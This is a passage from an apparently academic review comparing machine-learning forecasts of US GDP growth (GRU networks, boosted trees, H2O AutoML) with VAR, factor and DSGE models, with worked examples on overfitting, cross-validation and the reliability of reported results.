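An invented example with one input and one state shows what the gates add. Let x be growth in standard deviations from its average. The weights in both gates are 2, those in the candidate are 1, and the old state is 0.5, which stands for an expansion. After a slightly good quarter, with x at 0.5, both gates are σ(2), or 0.88. The candidate is tanh(0.5 + 0.88 × 0.5), or 0.74, and the new state is 0.88 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 0.74 = 0.53, close to the old one. After a slump, with x at −2, both gates fall to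 σ(−3), or 0.05. The candidate is −0.96 and the new state is −0.89, because the old state now has a weight of only 0.05. A linear state equation gives the old state the same weight in every quarter, so it cannot discount the expansion more heavily after a slump.

The state also always stays between −1 and 1, because it is an average of two numbers in that range. Long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, an older design, work similarly but have an extra gate and a separate memory.

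A GRU with three inputs and a 16-number state has 3 × (3×16 + 16×16) = 912 weights, not counting those in the forecast equation, whereas a VAR with four lags of three variables has 39 coefficients. Some of the GRU's weights matter mainly at turning points. In the example, the gates were useful because they closed in a slump, but US quarterly data contain only about a dozen recessions from which to learn when to close them.

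### Gradient-boosted trees

A regression tree splits the training data by yes-or-no conditions, such as whether growth was negative last quarter, and forecasts the average outcome in each of the resulting groups. To find a split, the software tries thresholds on each variable and keeps the one that reduces the squared error most. A single large tree overfits badly, so gradient boosting adds up many small ones:

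1. Forecast the training-set average for every quarter.
2. Draw a random part of the training data and compute the residuals, meaning actual growth minus the current forecast.
3. Fit a small tree to the residuals.
4. Multiply the tree's output by a learning rate, such as 0.1, and add it to the forecast.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of trees or when the error on held-out data no longer falls.

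Suppose growth averages 2.5% overall but −0.5% in quarters that follow a quarter of negative growth. If the first tree splits on this condition, the average residual in those quarters is −3 percentage points. With a learning rate of 0.1, the forecast for them moves from 2.5% to 2.2%, which leaves a residual of −2.7 points for the next tree. After ten trees with the same split, the forecast is 0.55%, about two-thirds of the way to −0.5%. More trees will bring it closer to −0.5%, which helps if the pattern is real, but stopping early reduces overfitting if the pattern comes from a few unusual quarters.

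XGBoost and LightGBM are fast versions of gradient-boosted trees. A random forest also uses many trees, but it grows large ones independently on random samples of the data and averages their forecasts. Its forecasts can never fall outside the range of outcomes in the training data, and those of other tree-based models cannot fall far outside it, which is a limitation when economic conditions are unprecedented.

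### How AutoML chooses a model

Fen and Undavia used the AutoML software in H2O, an open-source package. Quantargo's *h2o.automl*, a copy of the manual page for one version, gives the order in which AutoML trains its candidate models. It starts with three XGBoost models with preset options, a set of linear regressions that penalise large coefficients, and a random forest. It then trains five models from H2O's own gradient-boosting program, a neural network and a more heavily randomised forest. After that, it tries random settings for XGBoost, gradient boosting and neural networks until its time runs out. AutoML could in principle return a linear model as the best, but it does not consider GRUs, because its neural networks have no recurrent state.

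H2O compares the candidates using k-fold cross-validation, with five folds by default. It divides the training data into five random parts, trains each model on four and scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used once for scoring. A leaderboard ranks the models by their average score.

H2O also builds two stacked ensembles, one from all the models and one from the best model of each family, according to Mintlify's copy of the documentation. A stacked ensemble is a model whose inputs are the other models' forecasts. If XGBoost and a linear regression tend to err in opposite directions, for instance, a weighted average of the two can be more accurate than either. H2O estimates the weights from forecasts for the held-out folds, because a model that has memorised its training data would otherwise get too much weight.

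Random folds are a problem for time series. When the fourth quarter of 2008 is in the held-out fold, there is roughly a 64% chance that the quarters on both sides are in the training folds. A flexible model can then do well by interpolating between those quarters, which a forecaster in mid-2008 could not do. The problem is worse when the target is total growth over several quarters, because consecutive targets overlap. With data from many countries, the training folds may also contain the same quarter in France or Canada. If a model has all the lags it needs and forecasts only one quarter ahead, its errors are nearly independent and random folds do less harm.

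Fen and Undavia used k-fold cross-validation on the whole training set for AutoML, reasoning that it was not a sequential model. Their test data came later than all the training data, so this did not inflate the reported accuracy. But the cross-validation may have led the software to pick too flexible a model, which would have made AutoML's results worse than they could have been.

Researchers can avoid the problem while still using H2O. In its release documentation, the page *AutoML* describes an option to replace the random folds with user-defined ones, such as whole decades. According to another documentation page, *H2O AutoML*, users can also supply separate data for the leaderboard, which could be the most recent years before the test period.

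### Bias, variance and noise

Imagine fitting the same kind of model to many different histories that the same economy could have produced. The forecasts for a given quarter would differ from one history to the next. For squared errors, the expected error splits into three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the gap between the best possible forecast and the average of the forecasts a model would make if it were trained on many different histories of the economy. A linear model is biased if the true relationship is curved, however much data it has. Variance measures how widely the forecasts scatter around their average because each history is short. Noise comes from events that nobody could have forecast from the available variables. An overfitted model has high variance because it has fitted chance patterns in the history it was trained on.

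Here is an invented case with the noise at 4.0, so that even a perfect model has an RMSE of 2 points:

| Model and training data | Bias² | Variance | Noise | Total | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 211 observations | 0.30 | 0.05 | 4.00 | 4.35 | 2.09 |
| Flexible, 211 observations | 0.05 | 0.60 | 4.00 | 4.65 | 2.16 |
| Linear, 2,581 observations | 0.30 | 0.004 | 4.00 | 4.30 | 2.07 |
| Flexible, 2,581 observations | 0.05 | 0.05 | 4.00 | 4.10 | 2.02 |

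The sample sizes are those Fen and Undavia had for the United States alone and for 50 countries together. Variance is roughly inversely proportional to sample size, while bias stays the same, so the flexible model gains much more from extra data. In this case the two models would be equally accurate at about 460 observations. The flexible model's RMSE goes only from 3% worse than the other model's to 2% better, because most of the error is noise that no model can remove.

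### What it costs to estimate a linear regression

For a linear regression, the variance has a simple approximate formula. If the equation has k coefficients and the forecaster estimates them by least squares from n observations,

expected squared error ≈ noise × (1 + k/n)

The simplest model has only a constant. Its forecast is the average of n past values, and the variance of that average is the variance of the noise divided by n. Each additional coefficient adds about the same amount of variance to the forecast.

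One equation of a VAR with four lags of three variables has 13 coefficients. With 211 observations, estimating them adds about 6% (13/211) to the squared forecast error, or 3% to the RMSE. With 2,581 observations, it adds 0.5% to the squared error, so having 12 times as much data would reduce this model's RMSE by less than 3%. For an AR(2), which has three coefficients, the reduction would be less than 1%. If adding data improves a linear model by much more than that, something other than the number of observations must explain the improvement.

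The formula holds only if the equation is correct, its coefficients never change, the quarters being forecast resemble those in the training data, and the errors are independent and equally volatile. The number of coefficients, k, must also be small compared with the number of observations, n. Each equation of the 20-variable VAR described earlier has 81 coefficients, which is not small compared with 211 observations, so the formula's figure of 38% is too low.

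Pooled data are not independent, because recessions and oil shocks reach many countries at once. If growth shocks in any two of the 50 countries have a correlation of 0.2, the 2,581 observations give an estimate of average growth only about as precise as 240 independent observations would. The loss of precision is usually smaller for the coefficients on past growth. If countries differ, pooling them also adds a bias that this calculation leaves out.

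### Why 17,000 parameters can be fewer than they look

The formula describes unrestricted least squares, so it does not apply to Fen and Undavia's recurrent network, which has 17,000 parameters. If it did, the estimation error would be 81 times the noise with US data and nearly seven times the noise with pooled data, and nobody could forecast with the model.

Researchers restrict, or regularise, large models, and the Minnesota prior is one way to do this. In the earlier BVAR example, the data had a weight of 0.64 in estimating one coefficient and 0.10 in estimating another, with the rest of the weight on the prior. Statisticians count these coefficients as 0.64 and 0.10 of a parameter when they calculate a model's effective number of parameters. A BVAR with 1,620 coefficients and a tight prior may therefore behave like a model with a hundred.

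Neural networks have similar restrictions. A penalty on large weights works much like a prior centred on zero. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, so the forecast cannot depend too heavily on any one part. Early stopping leaves the weights near their starting values. Fen and Undavia's network contains a VAR(1) as a special case, and they note that training can start from that VAR's coefficients. A network that starts there and stops early will still forecast much like a VAR(1), however many weights it has.

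No simple formula gives a trained network's effective number of parameters, so researchers have to judge its variance from its errors on held-out data. The raw count is also weak evidence in a network's favour. Fen and Undavia attribute the network's good results on pooled data to its 17,000 parameters, but the count alone is not enough to establish that cause.

### Building a straight line out of steps

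Trees also have difficulty with linear relationships. Goulet Coulombe argues that economic series are mostly linear at short horizons, and that trees use much of their capacity on effects that a few linear terms would capture.

Because a tree forecasts a constant for each group, it can only approximate a sloping line with a staircase. Suppose one predictor is spread evenly over a range, growth rises with it in a straight line, and this predictable movement has the same variance as the noise. With m equal steps, the staircase misses the line by an average squared amount of 1/m², measured as a share of the noise. The forecaster also has to estimate m averages instead of the two coefficients of a line:

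cost of the staircase = 1/m² + m/n

cost of the line = 2/n

More steps reduce the first term and raise the second. With 211 observations, eight steps are best, and their error is 1.6% + 3.8% = 5.4% of the noise, compared with 0.9% for the line. With 2,581 observations, 17 steps are best, and their error is 1.0%, compared with 0.1% for the line. The staircase always has the larger error, but the gap shrinks from more than four percentage points to less than one.

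A real tree also has to estimate where the steps should go, which adds variance. Boosting and forests smooth the steps by combining many trees. With several predictors, a single tree has fewer observations for each prediction. Eight steps on each of two predictors produce 64 boxes, with about three observations in each. Boosting avoids most of this problem by fitting separate small trees to each predictor, but it still has to estimate a set of steps for every predictor.

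### Accuracy and sample size in real series

In 2018 Spyros Makridakis and two colleagues reported that simple statistical methods beat machine learning on 1,045 monthly series. In *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting* (2019), Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares suspected that the series were too short, since none had more than 144 observations. They collected 90 longer series from many fields, including physics and health care, and cut each to 1,000 observations. They trained ten methods on the first 18 observations, forecast the next one, added it to the training data and repeated the process to the end of the series.

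With up to about 144 observations, the statistical methods had better average ranks, which confirmed the earlier result. With more data, the machine-learning methods ranked better for forecasts one step ahead, but only about equally well for forecasts of the next 18 steps. Cerqueira and colleagues suggest that longer horizons may need still more data, or that iterating may have been the wrong way to forecast them.

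A US quarterly series, with about 300 observations, would be past the crossover, but the comparison is rough. Many of the 90 series were more frequent than quarterly and had nothing to do with economics. One of the five "machine-learning" methods was a penalised linear regression, and none was a neural network or a boosted tree. The advantage of machine learning was also small. For one-step-ahead forecasts over the whole exercise, the best machine-learning method had an average rank of 5.11 out of ten (lower is better), compared with 5.26 for ARIMA, an extended autoregression. Over 18 steps, ARIMA was the best, with an average rank of 4.77.

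### Simulations with a known answer

With real series, nobody knows whether the true relationship is linear, so it is hard to separate the effect of sample size from the effect of the relationship's shape. Goulet Coulombe controlled both in simulations published in May 2026. He generated data from eight processes, each with six predictors and random noise, and trained the models on 250, 500 or 1,000 observations. The signal-to-noise ratio, which is the variance of the predictable part divided by that of the noise, was 0.5, 1 or 2. He scored the models on 1,000 new observations and averaged the results over ten repetitions.

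The table shows the R², or share of the variation predicted, for ordinary least squares (OLS), a random forest (RF) and LightGBM (LGB) at a ratio of 0.5. Forecasting the average would give an R² of zero, and even the true equation would score only about 0.33 at this ratio.

| Process | OLS, n=250 | RF, n=250 | LGB, n=250 | OLS, n=1,000 | RF, n=1,000 | LGB, n=1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
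| Product of two predictors plus a logarithm | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Half linear, half curved | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Friedman 1 (curves plus two linear terms) | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Sine wave plus a logarithm | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Smooth peak | −0.02 | 0.19 | 0.14 | −0.01 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Jumps and U-shapes | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
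| Fast oscillation | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

On the linear process, OLS was the most accurate at every sample size and noise level. LightGBM with 1,000 observations did not match OLS with 250, as expected from the staircase arithmetic. At n=250 in the table, LightGBM's RMSE was about 7% higher than OLS's.

The amount of data decided the ranking on the three partly linear processes. Those three and the linear process gave 12 combinations of process and noise level at each sample size. OLS won outright in nine of them with 250 observations, six with 500 and four with 1,000. Less noise had the same effect as more data. On Friedman 1 with 250 observations, OLS was slightly ahead at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.5, but both tree methods were ahead at a ratio of 2, by 0.52 to 0.49.

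In the four strongly nonlinear processes, a tree method was always the most accurate, even with 250 observations. The random forest was usually more accurate than LightGBM, except on jumps and U-shapes, where LightGBM did better in eight of nine cases. Scarce data also hurt LightGBM more than the forest. At n=250 and a ratio of 0.5, the forest was more accurate on all eight processes, while at n=1,000 LightGBM was more accurate on five. On the fast oscillation, with little data and a lot of noise, LightGBM was less accurate than a straight line, even though the true relationship was far from linear.

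Even with 250 observations, the best choice therefore depends on how curved the relationship is, and a shortage of data is not always a reason to prefer linear models. But macroeconomic data are harder to forecast than the simulated data. Forecasters have hundreds of overlapping series instead of six independent predictors, successive quarters resemble each other, and relationships change over time. The signal is probably weaker too, since standard models forecast growth before 2008 little better than a constant did. All of this favours simple models. With only ten repetitions, differences of 0.01 in the table may also be due to chance.

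### What theory can guarantee

Simulations cover only the processes that a researcher thinks of. McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish (2012), in *Nonparametric risk bounds for time-series forecasting*, instead proved limits that hold for a very wide range of processes, whether or not the forecaster's model is correct. With a chosen probability, such as 95%,

future error ≤ error on the training data + penalty

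The penalty grows with the model's flexibility, measured by its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the largest number of points that a family of models can separate into two groups in every possible way. Straight lines on a sheet of paper can do that for three points but not four, so their VC dimension is three.

The penalty shrinks as the number of independent observations grows. Successive quarters are not independent, so McDonald and colleagues cut the series into blocks and use only every other block, leaving gaps long enough for the dependence to fade. This method counts 245 quarters of US data as about 25 independent observations.

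McDonald and colleagues applied the result to a real business cycle model, a simple early type of DSGE model with 11 parameters. The model's training error was 0.046, and the result guaranteed that its future error would be below 2.29. That limit is about 50 times the training error, although the paper calls the difference three orders of magnitude. They conclude that macroeconomic series are too short for any useful guarantee of this kind.

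The k/n formula gave a 6% increase in error for a VAR equation with a similar amount of data. The bound is much larger because it allows for almost the worst case, while the formula assumes that the model is correct. Actual errors may be far below the bound's upper limit of 2.29. The bound also assumes that the economy's behaviour is stable over time and that the dependence between distant quarters dies out, and nobody can verify the second assumption from the data. The theory gives no useful guarantee even for a small linear model, so we cannot use it to judge whether a GRU or a boosted tree is safe to use with 300 quarters.

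### How much data does a DSGE model need?

In the blog post *Your Favorite DSGE Sucks*, Shalizi (2022) recalls that the bounds suggested that thousands of years of data were needed, and that he and McDonald knew this might be too pessimistic. They therefore tried a test that favours the model as much as possible. In *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective*, McDonald and Shalizi (2022) generated artificial data from the Smets-Wouters model and re-estimated the same model on them. They estimated it on 100 to 1,100 quarters, tested the forecasts on the next 1,000 and repeated the exercise 100 times.

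McDonald and Shalizi reported that the forecast error fell until the model had about 400 quarters of data, then levelled off slightly above the error obtained with the true parameters. Many parameter estimates stayed far from their true values even with 275 years of data. They concluded that the model could never forecast well. Their result seems to support a weaker conclusion, since an error slightly above that of the true parameters is close to the best possible. Different combinations of parameters can imply nearly the same forecasts, so a model may forecast well before its parameters can be estimated accurately.

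The numbers are unreliable because the code contained errors. Joshua Brault examined it and posted an explanation, which the blog himaginary (2022) reproduces. The program drew each shock with the right standard deviation, then multiplied it by that standard deviation again. The productivity shock therefore had a standard deviation of 0.19 instead of 0.44, and the price mark-up shock 0.02 instead of 0.15. This made the simulated economy much too stable and distorted the relative sizes of its shocks. The "true" parameters in the comparison were therefore not the ones that had produced the data.

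In December 2022 Shalizi added a note that bugs affected all the numerical results. He still expected the general pattern to hold, because the older real business cycle model had behaved the same way with standard software. Some DSGE users doubt that the pattern holds. In a Dynare forum thread with the paper's title, one pointed out that similar simulations by Stephanie Schmitt-Grohé and Martín Uribe for a 2012 paper had worked fine.

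## Direct comparisons with DSGE and VAR models, horizon by horizon

Simulations show when a flexible model should forecast better than a linear one, but researchers have to test the models on the same quarters of real data to learn whether the US economy meets those conditions. Few have included a DSGE model, a VAR and machine-learning models in one test. The most detailed comparison, by Fen and Undavia (2022, revised 2024), gives results for forecasts one, two, three, four and five quarters ahead.

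### The models and their inputs

Fen and Undavia forecast annualised US GDP growth in the 46 quarters from 2008Q4 to 2020Q1. Their machine-learning models and VARs use GDP growth, consumption growth and the unemployment rate. In the 2024 version, they explain that they chose these variables with LASSO, a regression that sets the coefficients of weak predictors to zero. The AR(2) uses only GDP growth. The DSGE model is Smets and Wouters' with its original priors, and the factor model condenses 248 series into five to eight factors.

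The machine-learning models used fewer variables than the DSGE and factor models, but they were trained on data from 50 countries, while the DSGE and factor models in the main comparison used only US data. There are US-only and 50-country versions of both the VAR and the AR(2).

The recurrent network has about 17,000 parameters. The data pass through two ordinary layers of 64 and 128 units, then through a GRU with a 16-number state. A final linear equation combines that state with the latest data. In the 2024 version this equation has six outputs, so a single network forecasts every horizon. Training from different random weights gives slightly different networks, so Fen and Undavia average the forecasts of many networks.

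H2O's AutoML selected a different model for each horizon: XGBoost for one quarter ahead, H2O's own gradient boosting for two and three, a random forest for four and a feed-forward neural network for five. Its results for the first three quarters therefore come from boosted trees. Fen and Undavia suggest that the software favoured deep learning at long horizons because large networks are more flexible, but only one of the five selected models was a neural network.

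### Results at each horizon

The table gives the RMSE in percentage points of annualised growth.

| Model | Training data | h=1 | h=2 | h=3 | h=4 | h=5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML | 50 countries | 1.97 | 2.32 | 2.59 | 2.62 | 2.61 |
| RNN (GRU) | 50 countries | 2.35 | 2.52 | 2.50 | 2.62 | 2.60 |
| VAR(4) | 50 countries | 2.37 | 2.52 | 2.56 | 2.63 | 2.63 |
| AR(2) | 50 countries | 2.57 | 2.62 | 2.67 | 2.72 | 2.72 |
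| Factor model | US | 2.24 | 2.48 | 2.50 | 2.67 | 2.86 |
| Smets-Wouters DSGE, Bayesian | US | 2.79 | 2.95 | 2.89 | 2.80 | 2.71 |
| SPF median | – | 1.86 | 2.11 | 2.36 | 2.46 | 2.65 |

One quarter ahead, AutoML's RMSE is 29% lower than the DSGE model's. The margin shrinks to 21% at two quarters, 10% at three, 6% at four and 4% at five.

The DSGE model is easy to beat one quarter ahead, the shortest horizon. An AR(2) fitted to US data alone had an RMSE of 2.53 there, 9% below the DSGE model's. But four quarters ahead, the DSGE model's RMSE was 11% below that AR(2)'s. Real-time tests on the years before 2008 showed much the same pattern, so the DSGE model's performance was typical. The difference in training data also contributes to the 29% gap. With only US data, AutoML had a one-quarter RMSE of 2.41, 14% below the DSGE model's.

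The pooled VAR(4) and the factor model are harder to beat. AutoML's RMSE is 17% lower than the VAR(4)'s at one quarter, 8% lower at two, 1% higher at three, and within 1% at four and five. The factor model is the best of the economic models at the first two horizons, where AutoML's RMSE is 12% and 6% lower. At three quarters, the factor model's RMSE is 3% lower than AutoML's.

The recurrent network's RMSE is at most about 2% below the pooled VAR(4)'s, and they are equal at the two-quarter horizon. The network has 17,000 parameters but forecast about as well as a linear equation with 13 coefficients and the same three inputs.

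In the abstract of the 2022 paper, Fen and Undavia write that both the network and AutoML "outperform all tested baseline economic models". In the conclusion, they make the narrower claim that AutoML beats every baseline except at three quarters, and that the network beats them all from three quarters on. Even this slightly overstates the network's results, because it ties with the factor model at three quarters, both at 2.50. The abstract's claim holds only for the better of the two machine-learning models at each horizon, and only if a tie counts as a win. A forecaster in 2008 could not have known which of the two to use at each horizon.

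Fen and Undavia also say in their 2024 abstract that their models outperform the SPF at long horizons. "Long" here means five quarters ahead, where the margins are 0.04 and 0.05 points.

### Comparison with a constant forecast

Fen and Undavia do not include a constant forecast, but their regression tables let us calculate its error. Growth had a standard deviation of 2.53 points over the 46 quarters, so a forecast that always equaled the average, had it been known in advance, would have had an RMSE of 2.53.

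None of the models in the table reached that figure at four or five quarters, and the SPF reached it only at four. The comparison is unfair because nobody knew the test-period average in advance. Growth averaged about 1.7% over the test period and roughly 3% in the decades before, and a constant forecast of 3% would have had an RMSE of about 2.8. The pooled models were more accurate than that. But differences in accuracy between the models a year ahead probably depend mostly on how close their long-run averages came to 1.7%, because forecasts that far ahead hardly respond to recent data.

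One quarter ahead, the gaps between models reflect real differences in forecasting skill. AutoML predicted 39% of the variation in growth, compared with 46% for the SPF, 22% for the factor model, 14% for the network and 12% for the VAR(4). The pooled AR(2) and the DSGE model did worse than a constant forecast chosen in hindsight. Two quarters ahead, AutoML predicted 16% and the factor model 4%. Three quarters ahead, no model predicted more than about 2%.

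The DSGE model may have done poorly partly because it forecast too much growth. Fen and Undavia report that its one-quarter forecasts were on average 1.75 points too high, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 points for the other models. However, the 1.75 figure seems to come from another version of the model, which they fitted to pooled data by maximum likelihood, without priors. The column beside it is labelled "variance" but contains mean squared errors, and the DSGE model's entry corresponds to the maximum-likelihood version's RMSE of 3.05, not the 2.79 in the main comparison. In the maximum-likelihood version, the average overprediction accounts for a third of the mean squared error.

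McDonald and Shalizi saw a similar failure when they forecast recent US data with the Smets-Wouters model. Its forecasts of output, consumption and investment lagged well behind the 2009 recession, and ten years later the model was still predicting a stronger recovery than occurred. Bugs in their code make the size of these errors uncertain, but the direction matches Fen and Undavia's result.

The Smets-Wouters model also has no banks or credit spreads, a serious gap in a test that begins with a financial crisis. A DSGE model with a financial sector might have forecast better. In a 2013 study, Marco Del Negro and Frank Schorfheide found that a version with financial frictions compared favourably with the Blue Chip survey in forecasting growth during the Great Recession.

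### How much a single quarter counts

In 2008Q4, the first quarter of the test, GDP fell at an annual rate of more than 8%. That is about ten points below the average for the whole period. A model that forecast average growth for that quarter therefore missed by ten points, and its squared miss was 100. Spread over 46 quarters, this one miss adds

100 / 46 = 2.2

to the mean squared error. AutoML's entire mean squared error one quarter ahead was 3.9, and the pooled VAR(4)'s was 5.6.

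The gap between those two models is 1.7. It could have come from a single quarter in which the VAR missed by 10 points and AutoML by 4.5, since the difference in squared errors, averaged over 46 quarters, is (100 − 20) / 46, or about 1.7. The two models would then have been equally accurate over the other 45 quarters, and the 17% margin would reflect one good forecast. Fen and Undavia plot their forecasts but do not list the errors by quarter, so it is hard to tell how close this is to what happened.

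A Diebold-Mariano test guards against this kind of result. If two models have the same squared error in every quarter but one, the mean loss difference equals its standard error, so the test statistic is 1 however large the miss was, well short of the 2 needed for significance. Reaching 2 would take about four equally large wins, if the differences were otherwise zero and uncorrelated.

Fen and Undavia use the Diebold-Mariano test only to compare each model trained on pooled data with the same model trained on US data. They never test AutoML or the network against the best economic model, so AutoML's 12% margin over the factor model at one quarter may or may not be significant. The margins of 1% or less at four and five quarters are too small to support any ranking.

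### The same contest without recessions

Fen and Undavia also ran the comparison on the 41 quarters from 2009Q4 to 2019Q4, which contain no recession. They retrained the network and moved the first three quarters of 2009 into its validation set.

| Model | Training data | h=1 | h=2 | h=3 | h=4 | h=5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN, average forecast | 50 countries | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
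| AR(2) | 50 countries | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Factor model | US | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Smets-Wouters DSGE | US | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| SPF median | – | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The pooled AR(2), which has three coefficients, forecast more accurately than the network at all five horizons. Fen and Undavia judge the network slightly worse overall than the DSGE model and the pooled AR(2), but better than the factor model and an AR(2) fitted to US data.

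The five recession quarters left out of the rerun (the last of 2008, the first three of 2009 and the first of 2020) have a large effect on the results. One quarter ahead, they account for about half of the SPF's total squared error in the full test and about two-thirds of the pooled AR(2)'s. Five quarters ahead, the DSGE model was more accurate than the network in the expansion-only rerun (1.5 against 1.7) but less accurate in the full test (2.71 against 2.60).

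Fen and Undavia conclude that the network has an advantage in recessions and other abrupt changes, when the economy is least linear. They add that removing the recessions handicaps a flexible model, and that having recession quarters in the validation set probably made the network worse at forecasting an expansion. This interpretation is reasonable and fits the way a GRU's gates work. If it is correct, the network would be most useful when forecasts matter most. But the test period contains only the last three quarters of the Great Recession and the first quarter of the 2020 recession, which began with a pandemic that none of these inputs could have signalled. The network's success in 2008 and 2009 is in effect one observation, because those quarters belong to the same recession.

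The rerun did not include AutoML, which was the more accurate of the two machine-learning approaches at short horizons and might have done better than the network. From plots of the one-quarter forecasts, Fen and Undavia found that AutoML, the factor model and the network all forecast the Great Recession well, with AutoML the best. They also found that AutoML's XGBoost model followed the ups and downs of individual quarters during the expansion, which the other two could not.

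### What AutoML adds to the survey

A forecast can have a higher RMSE than another and still contain useful information that the other lacks. To test for this, Fen and Undavia regressed actual growth on two forecasts at once:

growth = a + b₁ × (SPF forecast) + b₂ × (AutoML forecast) + error

If b₂ is reliably different from zero, adding AutoML to the survey could improve on the survey alone. At one quarter, b₂ was 0.51 with a standard error of 0.24, significant at the 5% level. At two quarters it was 0.56 with a standard error of 0.40, and from three quarters on the standard error was larger than the coefficient. The survey's coefficient was significant at the 1% level from one to four quarters.

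AutoML had a lower RMSE than the survey only at five quarters. At that horizon neither forecast was significant, and together they explained 3% of the variation in growth, so the survey forecast contained almost no information about growth that far ahead.

Fen and Undavia also ran the regression without the survey, using the forecasts of AutoML, the DSGE model, the AR(2) and the factor model. AutoML was significant at the 1% level at one and two quarters and at the 10% level at three. The factor model was significant at the 10% level at one and two quarters, and the DSGE model and the AR(2) were not significant at any horizon. These results are better evidence for AutoML than the RMSE table because they come with standard errors, and they favor AutoML at the same two horizons. But a few recession quarters have a large influence on the coefficients, as they do on the RMSEs. Fen and Undavia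 don't mention correcting for the correlation between overlapping forecast errors, so the results beyond one quarter may look more certain than they are.

### Random starts and a missing baseline

Fen and Undavia trained their network 100 times from different random starting weights to address a common objection to neural networks, that a researcher can train many and report the one that happened to do well. The mean RMSE was between 2.4 and 2.6 at every horizon, with a standard deviation of 0.05 or 0.06. Replacing the GRU with an LSTM changed the results by no more than about 0.1.

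These checks show that the network's accuracy did not depend on a lucky start. But its lead over the pooled VAR(4) was small, between 0.00 and 0.06 points, which is no larger than the typical difference between random starts. Fen and Undavia recognise that the checks test only numerical stability, and that a model could still suit this particular period by chance.

In the repeated runs, the network with the lowest error on the validation data often forecast the test data less accurately than the average network. In the expansion rerun, the network chosen this way had an RMSE of 2.3 at two quarters, while the average of all the networks' forecasts had 1.7. A validation set of about 20 US quarters is evidently too short for choosing between networks, and Fen and Undavia recommend averaging them instead. Random starts also mattered more in that rerun, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 at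 the first three horizons.

The 2024 version has the same RMSE table as the original. Fen and Undavia list a BVAR with a Minnesota-type prior among that version's baselines, but none of their tables reports its accuracy. The omission matters because a well-tuned BVAR would probably have been more accurate than the four-lag VAR fitted to US data, which had an RMSE of about 3.0 at every horizon. Edge and colleagues found that a BVAR was no more accurate than an autoregression for GDP growth, so the missing result might not have changed the ranking. Without it, though, the claim to have beaten all the baselines is unsupported for the BVAR.

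### Revised data and a fixed training window

The use of 2020-vintage data throughout affects the models unequally. The BEA's first estimate for 2008Q4 was a fall of 3.8% at an annual rate, and later revisions more than doubled it. A forecaster predicting the next quarter in early 2009 would have used the smaller fall, but every model in this comparison used the larger one. All the models gained from this, but a model that reacts strongly to a slump probably gained the most. The one-quarter results are the most susceptible to this bias, and the case for AutoML depends on them.

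The second is the machine-learning models' fixed training window, which favors the economic models instead, because only they were updated with each new quarter's data. Fen and Undavia expect that regular retraining would have made the network and AutoML more accurate. It might have helped most in the expansion, when US growth settled at a lower rate than before.

Nobody has measured either effect in this comparison. Rerunning it with real-time US data and regular retraining would settle most of the doubt about the one-quarter result, even with revised data for other countries.

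### An earlier contest with 60 quarters of training data

Neural networks did much worse in an earlier comparison, *Was the Recent Downturn in US Real GDP Predictable?* (2015), by Balcilar, Gupta and colleagues. Every model used the same three US series (GDP, inflation and the three-month Treasury bill rate), taken from data vintages published in late 2006 and early 2007. The models forecast the level of GDP around a straight-line trend, one to eight quarters ahead, from 1999Q3 to 2006Q4.

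Their feed-forward neural network took three lags of each variable as inputs, and they tried up to nine hidden units, or up to 120 weights. They trained it on only 60 quarters and used the next 20 to choose its design. They also tried two kernel regressions, which forecast from past quarters that resemble the current one. One was fully nonparametric, and the other kept a linear term for each variable's own lags.

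The small DSGE model had 19 parameters and was estimated in two forms. The linear form is the usual approximation. The nonlinear form adds squared terms and products, so a large shock can have a more than proportional effect. The table shows RMSEs relative to a random walk in the level of detrended GDP.

| Model | h=1 | h=2 | h=4 | h=8 | Average, h=1 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 1.24 | 1.40 | 1.50 | 1.57 | 1.48 |
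| Kernel regression | 0.92 | 1.19 | 1.38 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Kernel regression with linear terms | 1.04 | 1.48 | 1.74 | 1.85 | 1.66 |
| VAR | 1.04 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| BVAR, Minnesota prior | 1.10 | 1.13 | 1.03 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| VAR with two regimes | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.02 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| DSGE, linear | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| DSGE, nonlinear | 1.02 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

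The network was less accurate than the random walk at every horizon. Its RMSE was 22% higher than the linear DSGE model's at one quarter and twice as high at eight quarters. The fully nonparametric kernel regression beat the VAR and both DSGE models at one quarter but fell behind at longer horizons. Balcilar and colleagues used each kernel forecast as an input to the next, which may be why the errors grew so much with the horizon.

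The most accurate model at one and two quarters was a VAR that switches between two sets of coefficients, one for each regime. The researchers specified the form of this nonlinearity in advance, which left far less to estimate from the data than in a neural network. The nonlinear DSGE model, whose form was also specified in advance, had the lowest average error. With 60 or 80 quarters of data, nonlinearity improved forecasts when economists specified its form, but made them worse when a model had to learn it from the data.

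The ranking depended on how Balcilar and colleagues removed the trend from GDP. With a straight-line trend, the nonlinear DSGE model ranked first on average accuracy. When they instead used the Hodrick-Prescott filter, which fits a smooth curve, both kernel regressions ranked above the DSGE model. They preferred the straight line because the filter uses later data to draw the trend at each date, but the change shows how fragile a ranking from 30 test quarters can be.

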